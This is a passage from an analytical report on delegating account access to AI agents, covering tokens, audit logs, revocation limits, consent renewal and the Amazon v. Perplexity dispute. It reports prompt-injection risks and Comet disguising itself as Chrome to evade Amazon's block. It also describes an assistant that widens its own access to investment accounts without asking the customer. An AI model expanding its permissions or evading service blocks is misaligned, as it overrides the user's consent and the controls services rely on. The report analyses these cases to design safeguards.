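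A leaking pipe is harder to catch. If the water bill jumps to $160 while electricity falls to $80, the total is $240 and every payment passes. A careful human assistant would ask Ruth about the water bill before paying. The AI agent might or might not ask, and no other company in the table would notice if it didn't. Ruth could have the issuer ask her about any water payment over $100, but she would have to think to set this rule before the pipe leaked.

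The arrangement also depends on the separate logins and the restricted token. If Ruth shared her own passwords and card number instead, all seven rules would depend on the agent and its provider.

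## Which records and revocation methods would work for AI agents

Ruth's water company would give her AI agent a separate login that limits which account the agent can pay. The company could then log the agent's actions separately from Ruth's and revoke the agent's access without affecting hers.

### Proving who the agent is and whom it works for

South and colleagues propose a system, which they call authenticated delegation, to let a website verify an agent, its user and the user's permission. It extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one company, the OpenID provider, vouch for a person's identity to other websites. The system uses tokens, which here means short signed records, unlike the card tokens that replace a card number. For Ruth it would work like this:

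1. Ruth logs in to her OpenID provider, which issues a token that identifies her. Everyday logins already use this kind of token.
2. She registers her agent with the provider, or the company that runs the agent does so automatically. The agent gets its own token, with a unique identifier and perhaps a description of what it can and cannot do.
3. Ruth signs a delegation token that refers to both of the others, which ties the permission to her and to this particular agent. It states what the agent may do and when the permission expires, and it can include an address for handling revocation.
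4. The agent presents the tokens to the water company. The company checks Ruth's signature, confirms that both identity tokens are genuine and that the permission is still in force, and refuses anything outside the scope.

The delegation token can also specify where the water company should report what the agent did. Ruth could issue separate credentials for work and home, so that a website could refuse an agent that tried to use the wrong ones.

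The signature is the weak point because few people look after a signing key themselves. The AI company would probably keep Ruth's key and sign when she clicked a button, so her signature would prove little more than a statement from the company would. The agent's token also shows only what somebody registered, and the company could later run a different model under the same token.

### What standards bodies have adopted

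The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has taken up a simpler design. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping ordinary OAuth tokens and putting the agent's identifier in one field and the user's in another. An OAuth grant today might name only ChatGPT, but the draft requires a unique identifier for each agent. It also forbids giving the language model access to the agent's credentials, so that a malicious web page cannot trick the model into revealing them.

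By September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft for further development. In this design, the server that issues the token attests to the user's consent, and the user signs nothing. This is easier to build, but it leaves the user without independent proof of what they agreed to.

Other proposals have gone less far. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposed that each consent request identify the particular agent and that the resulting token list the chain from user to agent. No working group adopted the draft before it expired in February 2026. The IETF also formed a group on how bots should identify themselves to websites, with its main specifications due in April 2026. Its methods could help a website tell known bots from unknown ones, but the website would still need to know whose permission a bot had.

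Banks and financial apps disagree about whether they need a new way to identify AI agents. The Financial Data Exchange (FDX), a non-profit, sets standards for sharing customers' financial data in the US and Canada. More than 114 million customer accounts connect through interfaces that follow them, according to FDX (2026). A July webinar recap from FDX (2026) reported that some companies wanted a signal showing which agent had acted and who operated it. Others thought existing contracts and registration were enough, because an agent has no standing of its own.

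Contracts may well be enough when a registered company runs the agent and connects through the bank's API, but they do not help a bank when an agent logs in with a customer's password. FDX's *Agentic AI, Open Finance, & Technical Standards* (2026) separates three things a bank may need to identify: the application and its operator, the model behind it, and the customer it acts for. Current methods typically identify at most one of these.

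### Who needs a record, and what it should contain

Ruth, her water company and a stranger who gets an email from her agent need different records. Ruth wants to know what the agent did and why. The water company needs to know which agent made a request, for whom and with what permission, so it can settle a dispute or block the agent. The stranger mainly needs to know that an AI agent wrote the message with Ruth's permission.

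Kasselman and colleagues set out a minimum record for services. It includes the agent, the user, what the agent tried to do, whether the service allowed it, and when. It also includes any risk assessment that affected the decision, and any revocation and its cause. This is more than Exchange's mailbox log offers, but it does not require the user's instruction or the agent's version.

Records should include the user's instruction because a valid action can still be wrong. A grocer's record of Geoffrey Fowler's egg purchase would show an ordinary order. Only his request to Operator shows that he had asked it to search for eggs rather than buy them.

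The version matters because a company can replace the model behind an agent without changing the agent's name, and users may not notice the change as an employer would notice a new assistant. Surapani and colleagues would register each agent's model, the source of its standing instructions, its memory and its right to create helper agents. They list a change of model or instructions as a possible reason to revoke access. They would also require new approval when an agent gains a tool, since an agent approved to read a calendar might otherwise gain access to email without anyone approving it.

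A record of helper agents should show what each one received and from whom. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes four kinds of record: conversations with the user, actions, delegations to helpers, and changes in permission. The user's system, the agent and the outside service each keep their own records, and a shared reference number links them. An investigator could then trace a payment to the sentence that prompted it.

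They want separate records because an agent's own log cannot settle a dispute about what the agent did. For instance, Operator gave Fowler the wrong total for the eggs. These records would not help if the service refused to keep them or if every party colluded.

Outsiders should see much less than this. Suppose an AI agent books a restaurant table for a meeting with a divorce lawyer. The restaurant needs a name and a time, but sending the full chain of records with the booking could reveal which other agents and companies worked on the task. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the chain with a meaningless identifier when a request leaves the organisation. The restaurant could quote the identifier in a dispute, but only the sender could look up what it refers to.

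### Too many entries to read

A parent can read a child's twelve card transactions at the end of the month, but if Ruth's agent generated 2,000 log entries a day, she would need almost three hours a day to read them at five seconds each.

A person who reads every log entry one at a time could easily miss harm that lies in the pattern of requests. FDX gives the example of an agent with permission to read a bank account that starts fetching the full transaction history every five minutes instead of once a day. It then makes 288 requests a day, all of which the agent's permissions allow.

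Software is better at this kind of checking. For example, in Kuehlewind and Birkholz's sample records, an agent creates a calendar event at 10:00 and at 10:01 gives a helper permission to send email. At 10:02 the user approves permission to change the calendar. If this were a real log, the agent would have changed the calendar two minutes before the user approved it and passed on an email permission that no other record shows it had. The samples only illustrate the format, so the mismatches are probably accidental, but a program that compared times and permissions would catch them immediately.

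A short summary, grouped by instruction, that highlights new payees, refused requests and unusual amounts would serve account holders better. The figures should come from the service's records, because a summary the agent wrote from memory could repeat the agent's mistakes.

### Finding where to withdraw access

To stop her agent completely, Ruth would have to switch it off in the AI company's settings, remove its login at both utilities and cancel its card token with the issuer. If she forgot one of these steps, the agent would keep that access. Taxpayers can more easily end a representative's authority before the IRS, because one register covers all their representatives.

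South and colleagues point to User-Managed Access, an existing extension of OAuth that could let a person set rules for all their agents in one place. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that services subscribe to security alerts, so that a revocation at one service reaches the others. A service that receives an alert must stop relying on any saved copy of the permission. Neither method works at a shop that has not adopted it, and most shops will not have done so for a while.

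A single control panel would also hold a list of the banks, clinics and shops its owner uses. South and colleagues describe an alternative in which the agent carries credentials that reveal only the facts each website needs. This is better for privacy, but they note that revocation would take extra work to build.

The control panel should let users pause an agent as well as delete it. Surapani and colleagues distinguish suspended agents from retired ones and would keep the records of both. Ruth could then suspend the agent while she investigated a strange payment, without destroying the evidence.

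### How much an agent can spend before revocation takes effect

Revocation is rarely instant. Many services accept a token until it expires without asking the issuer whether the user has withdrawn it. A simple formula limits the loss during the delay:

L ≤ min(B, r × a × T)

After the account holder revokes access, the loss cannot exceed what remains under the spending cap or what the delegate has time to spend before the revocation takes effect, whichever is smaller. That is, L ≤ min(B, r × a × T), where L is the loss, B is the unspent part of the cap, r is the number of actions per hour, a is the largest loss from one action, and T is the delay in hours.

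The numbers in this table are invented to show the difference between a human delegate and an AI agent that both make bad purchases:

| | Human assistant | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases per hour (r) | 6 | 600 |
| Largest loss per purchase (a) | $40 | $40 |
| Delay (T) | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| r × a × T | $120 | $12,000 |
| Unspent cap (B) | $500 | $500 |
| Most that could be lost (L) | $120 | $500 |

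The human acts slowly, so the loss is $120 with or without the cap. With the AI agent, the cap prevents a further $11,500 of losses. Without a cap, the service would have to cut the agent off within 18 seconds to keep the loss to $120.

The account holder also has to notice the problem before revoking access. If both delegates began misspending at midnight and the account holder revoked access at 8:00 a.m., the human could in theory spend $2,040 by 8:30. The $500 cap would therefore limit the losses from both delegates, and overnight it would do more good than fast revocation.

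For the formula to work, the cap must cover pending payments, and the number of actions must include those of every helper. If the cap resets at midnight on the last day of the month, the agent gets a second $500. Many losses have no price or cap. If an agent has permission to send email, for example, B does not limit the harm, and a single message containing a medical record may do all of it before anyone can react.

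Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, makes a similar calculation for requests to a service. If a credential remains usable for 60 seconds after revocation, a person making one request a second gets 60 more, while an agent making 100 a second gets 6,000. Parakhin simulated four ways of ending the agent's access:

- Letting the credential expire after 60 seconds allowed 6,000 requests.
- Having the agent's system check whether the credential was still valid allowed 2,400.
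- Sending out an immediate notice, which took five seconds to arrive, allowed 500.
- Making the agent ask for a new credential after every 50 requests allowed 50.

These results largely follow from the numbers Parakhin put in, so they do not measure how real services perform. They do show the advantage of counting requests, since a faster agent reaches its limit of 50 sooner but cannot exceed it. Parakhin puts the overhead of the extra checks at 2% to 10%. The limit applies to each permission separately, though, so ten helpers with 50 requests each could still make 500.

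Requiring Ruth's agent to check in after every three purchases would limit the loss in the table to $120, the same as for the human. Ruth would hardly notice the restriction, because the agent normally pays two bills a month.

### Helper agents and unfinished work

Withdrawing an AI agent's access may not stop the helpers it created. In some systems, an agent can give a helper a narrower permission without contacting the service that issued the original, so the service may have no record of the helper. Parakhin quotes the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, as calling revocation across such chains of delegated permissions "largely unsolved".

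Revoking an agent's access also may not stop work it has already started. Suppose a man asks an AI agent to plan a holiday. The agent reserves a hotel room and schedules a job to confirm the reservation at midnight. At six in the evening the man changes his mind and cancels the request. The agent's provider acknowledges the cancellation, shuts down the program and revokes its token. The scheduled job still runs at midnight on another company's computer and completes the purchase of the room.

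Zhu and Wang (2026) describe the limits of each of those steps in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. Cancellation under MCP is a request, which the other side may be unable to carry out in time. Ending the program stops only that program. Revoking a token has no effect on a job that no longer needs it.

Shutting down everything connected to the agent would also be a mistake. If the man's sister used the same helper for her own trip, stopping it would cancel her plans too. Zhu and Wang would let the helper continue her work under her permission alone, but bar it from finishing his work.

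Their solution places a barrier at each service that can complete an action. After the man cancels, the hotel refuses anything that depends on his old permission and reports what it had accepted before the barrier went up. The system declares the work stopped only when every service has reported on its part. If one has not replied, the result stays "indeterminate", however long the system waits. In their tests, late actions went through when the system only cancelled the task, but failed when it also put up a barrier.

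Those tests involved no real outside services, and getting real ones to participate is the main difficulty. A hotel has little reason to build a barrier for another company's AI agent. Until it does, an accurate "stop" button would show the user which bookings it could not confirm as cancelled.

Zhou and Zhang consider a purchase that times out, leaving the agent unsure whether it went through. Revoking the agent's access prevents a second attempt but doesn't show whether the first succeeded. Zhou and Zhang recommend counting the item as possibly bought until the shop confirms either way. If every attempt at the purchase had the same reference number, the shop could recognise a repeated order, as long as the agent didn't switch shops or split the order in two.

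### Data the agent has already copied

Revocation stops an agent from collecting more data, but the agent may keep what it already has. The same is true of people and ordinary apps. A payments app will usually keep a customer's account number after the customer disconnects their bank.

Copied data is harder to find when an AI agent holds it. FDX describes a budgeting agent that has absorbed six months of bank transactions into its long-term memory. When the customer revokes access, the agent still has summaries and spending patterns drawn from the data. A company can delete a database row fairly easily, but it will have more trouble finding every note that an agent wrote because of that row, such as "probably separated from his wife in March".

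Google's rule that developers must delete Workspace data after a user disconnects is a good start, but it would need to explicitly cover notes an agent makes from that data. An agent's memory could label each note with its source account, so that disconnecting the account also deletes its notes. Notes that combine data from several accounts would need a stricter rule, probably deletion when the user disconnects any of those accounts. Data is much harder to delete once a model has been trained on it, so the company should get separate consent before training.

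Nothing can recall data that the agent has sent to somebody else. For medical and financial records, limiting what the agent can read is therefore more useful than revoking its access quickly.

### Consent that renews itself

Expiry dates, like the one a Canadian taxpayer can set for a representative, protect people who forget to revoke access. That protection depends on a person deciding whether to renew the access, and an AI agent can make that decision instead.

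In an example from FDX, a customer asks an AI assistant to connect a bank account to a budgeting app and keep it connected. Twelve months later, the permission is due to expire, and the assistant renews it. Six months after that, the app requests access to the customer's investment accounts as well, and the assistant approves the request because it decides that this fits the customer's financial goals. Three years after the original instruction, nobody has asked the customer anything, but the bank's records would show an unbroken series of valid consents.

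The renewal and the investment accounts should be treated differently. The customer asked the assistant to keep the account connected, so renewing the same access is at least what they wanted at the time, but they never mentioned investments. Zhou and Zhang are right that an agent can use what it knows to make choices within a permission, but not to expand the permission.

Several changes together would restore the safeguard. The assistant's authority to renew should have its own expiry date, which the assistant cannot extend. FDX lists time limits on delegation and extra identity checks for risky actions among the ideas under discussion, but it had not settled on a standard by July. The bank should also use a channel the assistant does not control to send the customer any request for wider access.

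Kasselman and colleagues describe a method in which the server that grants access sends a prompt to the user's phone, and the user approves or refuses it there. A click on "allow" inside the agent's own app would not be enough, because the agent or its provider could report a click that never happened. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the existing protocol suits requests made at the start of a task better than those that arise midway. This method would also fail if the agent could operate the phone or read its notifications.

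The approval should apply to one exact request. Blackburn and colleagues do this for payments by computing a short code from the payee, amount and other details. Any change to them produces a different code and invalidates the approval. A bank could do the same for consent, so that if a customer approved access to a current account for a year, the assistant could not reuse the approval for investments or for a second year.

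None of this works if the assistant logs in with the customer's password and the bank mistakes the assistant for the customer. The bank would have to recognise the assistant, or require proof that the customer is present at each renewal. A passkey that needs a fingerprint could provide that proof, unless the assistant can also use the password manager that holds the passkey.

More prompts would lead people to approve requests by reflex again. A reasonable compromise is to let the assistant renew unchanged, view-only access for up to two years and have it ask the customer about everything else. The prompt should show what the app has used, so that a customer who sees that it has not opened their savings account in a year can remove access to that account. If the customer does not reply, a budgeting app's access should lapse. For an agent that pays the electricity bill, the customer needs a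 longer warning that includes the date of the first payment the agent would miss.

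## Why services rarely offer delegated access

A bank can ask a customer to approve an AI agent's request only if the bank knows an agent made it. That usually requires a separate login for the agent. Few services offer one, and many don't offer one to human delegates either. Some of their reasons for not doing so apply to human delegates as well as agents, while others apply only to software. Most of the evidence about these reasons comes from the services, their trade bodies or their critics, all of whom have a stake in the debate.

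### Reasons that also apply to people

Many banks run systems designed for one user per account, as Leeds and Lloyds told ombudsmen. Old software may explain why a bank refuses delegated access today. But the FCA, which regulates these banks, has suggested that firms could improve access by spending more on it, so they would have little excuse for still refusing in ten years.

FDX reported in July 2026 that most North American banks and other holders of financial data had not built a way for outside companies to make payments or changes for customers, except in individual partnerships. They have, however, built read access on a large scale. A budgeting app can often show that a bill is due but can't pay it. One speaker at FDX's webinar warned that building the infrastructure for AI agents could take significant time and money.

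Cost is a stronger objection when few people would use the feature. Few people in Britain use third-party mandates, for example, so a bank could reasonably question whether to rebuild its app to support them. But low use is partly a result of poor service, and the bank never counts the people who share a password instead. Without the banks' own figures, outsiders can only guess whether a second login would pay for itself.

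AI agents could give services more reason to offer delegated access. In *Who Does the Agent Work For?*, Hedges cites research in which 57% of bank customers worldwide would consider using an outside company's AI agent for their finances if their bank didn't offer one. Far fewer may actually use one, but a login built for agents could also serve attorneys and carers, who need the same separate identity, limits and audit log.

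Fraud checks are another obstacle. Checks like the one that caught L using Mrs G's app compare each payment with one person's habits, so a second person using the same login looks like a thief. This is a good reason to forbid credential sharing, but it is also a reason to offer delegated access, because a bank that knew L was making the transfers could have compared them with L's own habits.

AI agents may set off these checks more often. In *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, Gorelov imagines a customer who tells an AI assistant to check her current account daily and move anything above $2,000 into savings. Constant automatic transfers could confuse systems that look for fraud and money laundering by comparing payments with normal human behaviour. Gorelov, who works for the consultancy Klaros Group, gives no data on how often this happens.

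Banks also worry about being blamed when delegated access goes wrong. Under the card rules, the account holder often bears the loss when a delegate makes a mistake, so a bank's legal exposure may be small, but Gorelov points out that leaving customers unprotected could still damage the bank's reputation. FDX heard from the industry that customers often turn to their bank when something goes wrong, even if an AI agent or another company's app is at fault. The bank then has to investigate and may have to refund a loss to keep the customer. Banks can face the same problem when a customer's attorney is dishonest.

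Third parties' privacy matters too, because an account often contains information about people who never agreed to the delegation. A human Gmail delegate can read what the account holder's friends have written to them, and an AI agent with the same access also passes it to the company that runs the model. Zhang and Xu (*Delegation Rights*, 2026) consider this risk greatest in closed social networks, where contacts and group conversations belong partly to other people. This is the two academics' judgement rather than a finding about how often such leaks occur.

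### Telling AI agents from customers

The most distinctive concern about AI agents is that a bank may not know when one has logged in. In its April brief, FDX describes a bank that sees a surge of logins followed by the same pattern of activity, in which the user opens the transaction history and exports it. Some of these logins come from AI assistants that customers have authorised, and others come from unauthorised scrapers, which are programs that collect data in bulk. Most bot-detection systems cannot tell them apart, so a bank that blocks the scrapers may also block its customers' assistants.

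According to slides from FDX's July webinar, *Agentic AI & Open Finance*, some banks already see this traffic, which is rising, and find it harder to distinguish from "real humans". Some well-known AI tools will not log in to a bank to collect transactions, but people can still do this with open-source software. These are banks' own reports, which FDX, an industry body, passed on without counts, so they are better evidence that banks are concerned than of how widespread the problem is.

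The difficulty justifies asking AI agents to identify themselves, but not refusing those that do. Yet an agent can be blocked because it identifies itself. For *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) visited merchants' websites with software that declared what it was and who ran it. Of four large merchants they assessed fully, three blocked the software from their offer pages. In a wider check of 555 merchant sites, the software could not read the home page at 105 (18.9%). The proportion ranged from 8% of sports and venue sites to 43% of the 35 travel sites.

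The software visited only public pages and never logged in, so the merchants had no sign that a customer had sent it. They may have been blocking bots in general. A company that builds shopping agents would still have a reason to disguise them.

Server load is a simpler problem. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) reports being told by platforms that an AI agent answering one question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. This claim is second-hand and comes without measurements. The paper also cites figures from the network company Cloudflare in which bots collecting training data produced up to 32 times as much traffic as agents acting for users in 2025. A website could manage heavy use by limiting how many pages each agent may request per minute, which would leave most users' agents unaffected.

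### Advertising and control of the customer

The fullest public account of why a service doesn't offer delegated access comes from Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet. Comet's AI agent can shop on Amazon in the user's logged-in account. In October 2025 Amazon's lawyer demanded that Perplexity stop this, and Amazon then sued.

Kaba (2025), in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, sets out Amazon's objections to Perplexity's Comet. Amazon requires AI agents to identify themselves, but Comet presented itself as Google's Chrome browser. When Amazon blocked it in August 2025, Perplexity released a version that got around the block within 24 hours. Kaba argues that Comet is vulnerable to prompt injection and that Amazon has had to do a lot of work to trace it. He also argues that Comet may not choose the best price or delivery method. For example, it doesn't offer to add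 a product to an upcoming delivery.

The letter never mentions advertising, but Amazon's court complaint does, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Advertisers pay for people to see their ads, so Amazon has to detect views by AI agents and remove them before billing. Amazon presents this as an engineering cost rather than a threat to its income.

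Outside observers point to a larger interest, Amazon's advertising revenue. EMARKETER, a market research firm, notes that advertising brought Amazon $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and that the ads could lose value if AI agents do the shopping. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* points out that an agent can ignore the sponsored products that sellers pay Amazon to place high in search results. The blog's author, who used to work at Mozilla and openly sides with users over websites, accepts that prompt injection is a real danger but doubts that it explains the lawsuit, because criminals have easier ways to defraud Amazon's customers.

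That inference is plausible but not conclusive. The blog also acknowledges that a dishonest seller could hide instructions in a product photo on Amazon's own site, and that a browser would struggle to defend against this. Amazon has good reason to care about such an attack, regardless of any effect on its advertising. Customer Experience Dive reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects the company to work with outside agents eventually, while promoting its own agent, Rufus. He may want safer agents, better commercial terms or both.

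Banks have a similar interest in keeping customers to themselves. Hedges, a former chief data officer at Visa, argues that banks have long profited from the effort it takes to move money elsewhere. An AI agent could move a customer's spare cash to earn an extra 0.1 percentage points of interest. On $20,000 that is $20 a year, which few people would bother to collect. Hedges cites consultants' estimates that banks could lose 20% or more of their net interest income within three to five years.

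These forecasts show that banks have a motive to resist AI agents, but not that any bank has acted on it. Hedges gives a more direct example from another industry, the pizza chain Little Caesars, which kept purchases out of its ChatGPT app to retain customer data and the customer relationship.

### The case for presuming that delegation is allowed

Pattison and colleagues want services to justify their restrictions instead of making users justify their agents. They propose three principles:

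- **Delegation.** People who are entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an authenticated AI agent.
- **Transparency.** Services should disclose which agents they restrict and why, and agents should identify themselves and the people they act for. Where a person could browse anonymously, the agent need only prove that somebody authorised it.
- **Proportional restriction.** A service should restrict agents only to address a concrete risk, using the least restrictive method that works.

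Their main argument for the first principle is that a delegate claims no new right. For example, when a relative makes medical decisions for an unconscious patient, a hospital that ignores the relative also overrides the patient. They also compare an AI agent to a web browser, which is chosen by the user rather than the website. This comparison is weaker because a browser doesn't decide what to buy, and much of the worry about agents comes from the decisions they make.

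The third principle is the most useful in practice. A restriction must serve its stated aim, there must be no milder alternative, and it must do no more harm than good. Suppose a shop bans AI agents because a malicious listing might trick one into buying something. The shop could instead let agents search but require customers to approve each order on their phones. If that prevented unwanted purchases just as well, the ban would violate the principle.

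Services could rely on security tests as well as actual incidents, so they would not have to wait for customers to lose money. Pattison and colleagues accept fraud, server load and other people's privacy as grounds for a restriction. They would also let some places, such as support groups, stay human-only. They reject restrictions that protect a company from competition or stop customers from taking their data elsewhere.

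Pattison and colleagues are less certain about advertising. They compare AI agents to ad blockers, which people may lawfully use, and suggest that lost ad revenue may not justify a ban. But the legality of ad blockers doesn't oblige websites to serve people who use them, and some sites turn those people away. Pattison and colleagues hope that agents will make small payments for what they read. Until that happens, a free website that loses its ad revenue will need another source of income.

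### Would the delegate otherwise have paid?

Pattison and colleagues argue that a service should accept AI agents even if it refuses human delegates. They reason that a person who uses someone else's access gets a benefit they would otherwise have had to buy, but an AI agent is not a potential customer, so the service loses no sale.

A company that bans customers from sharing paid subscriptions is plainly protecting its sales. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026), a study of shared chatbot accounts, describes people who split the cost of a paid plan because the full price seemed too high. Some found strangers to share with through websites that organise such groups. *I Might be Using His... But It is Also Mine!* (2026) describes shared streaming accounts where people who paid nothing sometimes locked out those who had paid.

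Services restrict caregivers and attorneys because of identity checks, fraud, privacy and old software, not to prevent lost sales. L could not have bought her own access to Mrs G's savings, and a son who reads his father's blood test is not trying to avoid paying for one. The US Social Security Administration offers free online accounts but forbids even spouses to share one. Most of the reasons for restricting these human delegates also apply to AI agents.

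The claim can also fail for AI agents. According to Kaba, in 2024 Perplexity placed orders for its users through a small number of Amazon accounts that it managed itself, some of them with Prime, Amazon's paid membership. If that gave shoppers the benefits of Prime without a membership, Amazon did lose potential sales. A service may also set its flat monthly fee on the assumption that customers use it for only part of the day, and an agent that uses it all night could cost the service more than the customer pays.

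The presumption in favour of delegation still holds, but it can't rest on a difference between people and software. If lost sales don't explain why a bank keeps an attorney out of its app, the bank should have to justify that restriction as well. A principle that protected Ruth's AI agent but not L would be hard to defend.

### Who should have the final say?

Zhang and Xu use an economic model to ask who should control whether an AI agent may work in a user's account. The parties in the model are the user, the company that provides the agent, and the platform that runs the account. Each invests before they bargain over the benefits. The user sets up tasks and learns to supervise the agent, the provider adapts the agent to the platform, and the platform spends money on security and reliable servers.

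Under platform control, the platform can block the agent for any reason. Suppose Ruth spends a weekend teaching her agent how she shops, and its provider spends months adapting it to one shop's website. The shop can then threaten to block the agent unless Ruth and the provider give up much of the benefit. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Ruth and the provider can anticipate this, so they invest less.

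The model divides the benefits using the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join. The division depends partly on F, the value that the user and provider could produce without the platform's cooperation. A veto makes F zero. If the user has a right to delegate, F is positive, and for any given level of investment the shares change as follows:

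user's gain = F/6; provider's gain = F/6; platform's loss = F/3

If F is $60, for example, the user and the provider each gain $10 and the platform loses $20. The user and the provider both have more reason to invest, because their investment raises F.

User control creates a different problem, because some of the harm from a careless agent falls on other people. An agent that summarises Ruth's group chat might leak a friend's medical news. Fraud can hurt a seller, and too many requests can slow a website for everyone. In the model, the provider receives only a third of the benefit from reducing such harm, so it spends too little on safety.

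Zhang and Xu propose a third option, certified delegation. A platform could still refuse agents that fail a published safety standard, but it couldn't refuse a compliant agent merely because it is software. The standard would cover the user's authorisation, revocation, audit logs, limits on traffic and data, and responsibility for mistakes. Similar rules already exist for people. The IRS accepts only eligible representatives, and many US states limit a bank's grounds for rejecting a notarised power of attorney.

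Which arrangement works best depends on the service:

- User control does best where users and agents create much of the value and can manage fairly well without the platform's help. Comparing prices in an online shop is a likely case.
- Platform control does best where the platform's infrastructure matters most and mistakes hurt outsiders, as in a private messaging network.
- Certified delegation does best where both the benefits and the risks are large, provided that someone can check agents at a reasonable cost. Banking probably belongs here.

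A platform that certifies agents knows its own weaknesses but could write a standard that only its own agent can meet. A government agency would be more neutral but probably slower. Zhang and Xu favour independent auditors under public oversight where the platform competes with the agents it would be judging. Even a fair standard could be too expensive for small developers to meet, which would leave users with only a few large companies' agents to choose from.

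Zhang and Xu also ran simulations, which they present as illustrations of the model, not estimates for any real company. Platform control lost 19.5% of the benefit possible in an ideal outcome, user control 17.5% and certified delegation 9.5%. They chose the inputs themselves, and some results don't follow from the formulas they give. With their stated inputs, the ideal level of investment should produce output of about 16.8, but they report 12.39.

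The simulations also don't test whether a veto keeps out dangerous agents, which is a bank's main argument for having one. In the model, harm depends only on how much the provider invests, and the platform always reaches a deal with the provider. Expected harm is therefore slightly higher under platform control than under user control. Most of the gain from certification comes from the standard making the provider invest far more, which Zhang and Xu acknowledge might require a subsidy or some other incentive. The hold-up argument is worth taking seriously even though the simulated percentages aren't.

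### Protecting users or protecting revenue

The services' best reply is that the customer chooses the AI company, but other people bear part of the risk. When an agent empties an account, the customer calls the bank, which must investigate software that it didn't choose and may not have known about. If the bank had to prove that a class of agents was dangerous before blocking it, a criminal posing as an authorised agent could keep working while the bank collected evidence. Amazon can add that it asked for identification and that Perplexity responded by evading its block.

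This argument strongly supports requiring agents to identify themselves and letting services suspend them immediately when something looks wrong. It is a much weaker reason to refuse an agent that identifies itself, accepts limits and has passed a security test. A service that wants to protect its advertising could charge such an agent a published fee, so users could at least see what they were paying for.

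A service's conduct would help to show which motive was stronger:

| What to look at | Suggests protection of users | Suggests protection of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| The service's own agent and its partners' agents | They pass the same security tests as everyone else's | They skip the tests, or a partner gets in by paying |
| An outside agent that identifies itself and passes the tests | The service admits it | The service still refuses it |
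| Low-risk tasks, such as comparing prices | The service allows them and restricts payments | The service blocks them but welcomes purchases |
| An offer to make up for lost advertising | The service still insists on better security | The service drops its objection |
| When the restriction began | After an incident or a worrying test | Just before the service launched its own agent |

No single row would be conclusive. For example, a partner might both pay a fee and pass a strict test, or a company might launch its own agent in the same month as a real attack. Amazon's eventual agreements with outside agents would be informative, especially if they showed whether Rufus had to meet the same requirements.

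Researchers could gather some of this evidence themselves. de Valois-Franklin and colleagues already compare how a merchant treats software that declares itself with how it treats an ordinary browser operated by an AI assistant while the user watches. With the consent of customers and services, researchers could run a similar test on logged-in accounts. They could give the same task to a person, an unknown agent, a certified agent and the service's own agent, then compare what the service allowed each to do.

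Companies hold other evidence. A bank could publish the rates of fraud and complaints in sessions where it knew an AI agent was acting, alongside the rates for human customers of similar age and wealth. Internal forecasts would also help. If a shop's managers approved a ban after reading an estimate of lost advertising revenue but no security report, the shop's public statements about safety would deserve little weight.

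The way a bank treats human delegates is often public, and it can help explain why the bank refuses AI agents. An attorney who pays a parent's care home is unlikely to threaten the bank's profits, so a bank that keeps both attorneys and agents out of its app may just have old software. If it gives attorneys full access but refuses every agent, it needs a reason that applies only to software agents, and customers should be able to ask what it is.

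## Whether a service may refuse an AI agent the user has authorised

A US service can generally still refuse an AI agent that its customer has authorised, but it has lost one way to enforce the refusal. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that Amazon's hacking-law claim against Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that shops in customers' accounts, would probably fail. Amazon can still block the assistant or forbid its customers to use it. A Senate bill would limit the largest platforms' power to do this.

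### The assistant and the injunction

When a Comet user who has logged in to Amazon asks the assistant to find a kettle, the assistant takes a screenshot of the browser and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. The browser on the user's computer carries out that step and exchanges the data with Amazon. Perplexity's servers do not communicate directly with Amazon's, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that Amazon's expert conceded this. Perplexity added in its appeal that the assistant cannot log in to an account by itself and that users must authorise purchases manually.

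Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to identify the assistant in Comet's user-agent string, the label a browser sends to websites, because Amazon could have used it to block the assistant. According to PPC Land, Amazon's complaint also alleges that a Perplexity executive falsely claimed Comet was not "agentic", and that Amazon raised the matter twice with Perplexity's chief executive in September 2025.

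Amazon sued Perplexity that November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond its authorisation, obtained information by doing so, and caused at least $5,000 of losses within a year.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon, finding that Perplexity probably had its users' permission to enter their accounts but also needed Amazon's. She issued an injunction that barred the assistant from Amazon and required Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The injunction never took effect because the appeals court paused it on 17 March, the day it was due to start (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity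 AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

### Who "accesses" Amazon

At a hearing in June, Eric Tung, one of the appeals judges, suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. He said much of the case depended on finding the right analogy, according to a wire report carried by Stockopedia. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held instead in its ruling of 4 August that it is the user who enters Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help.

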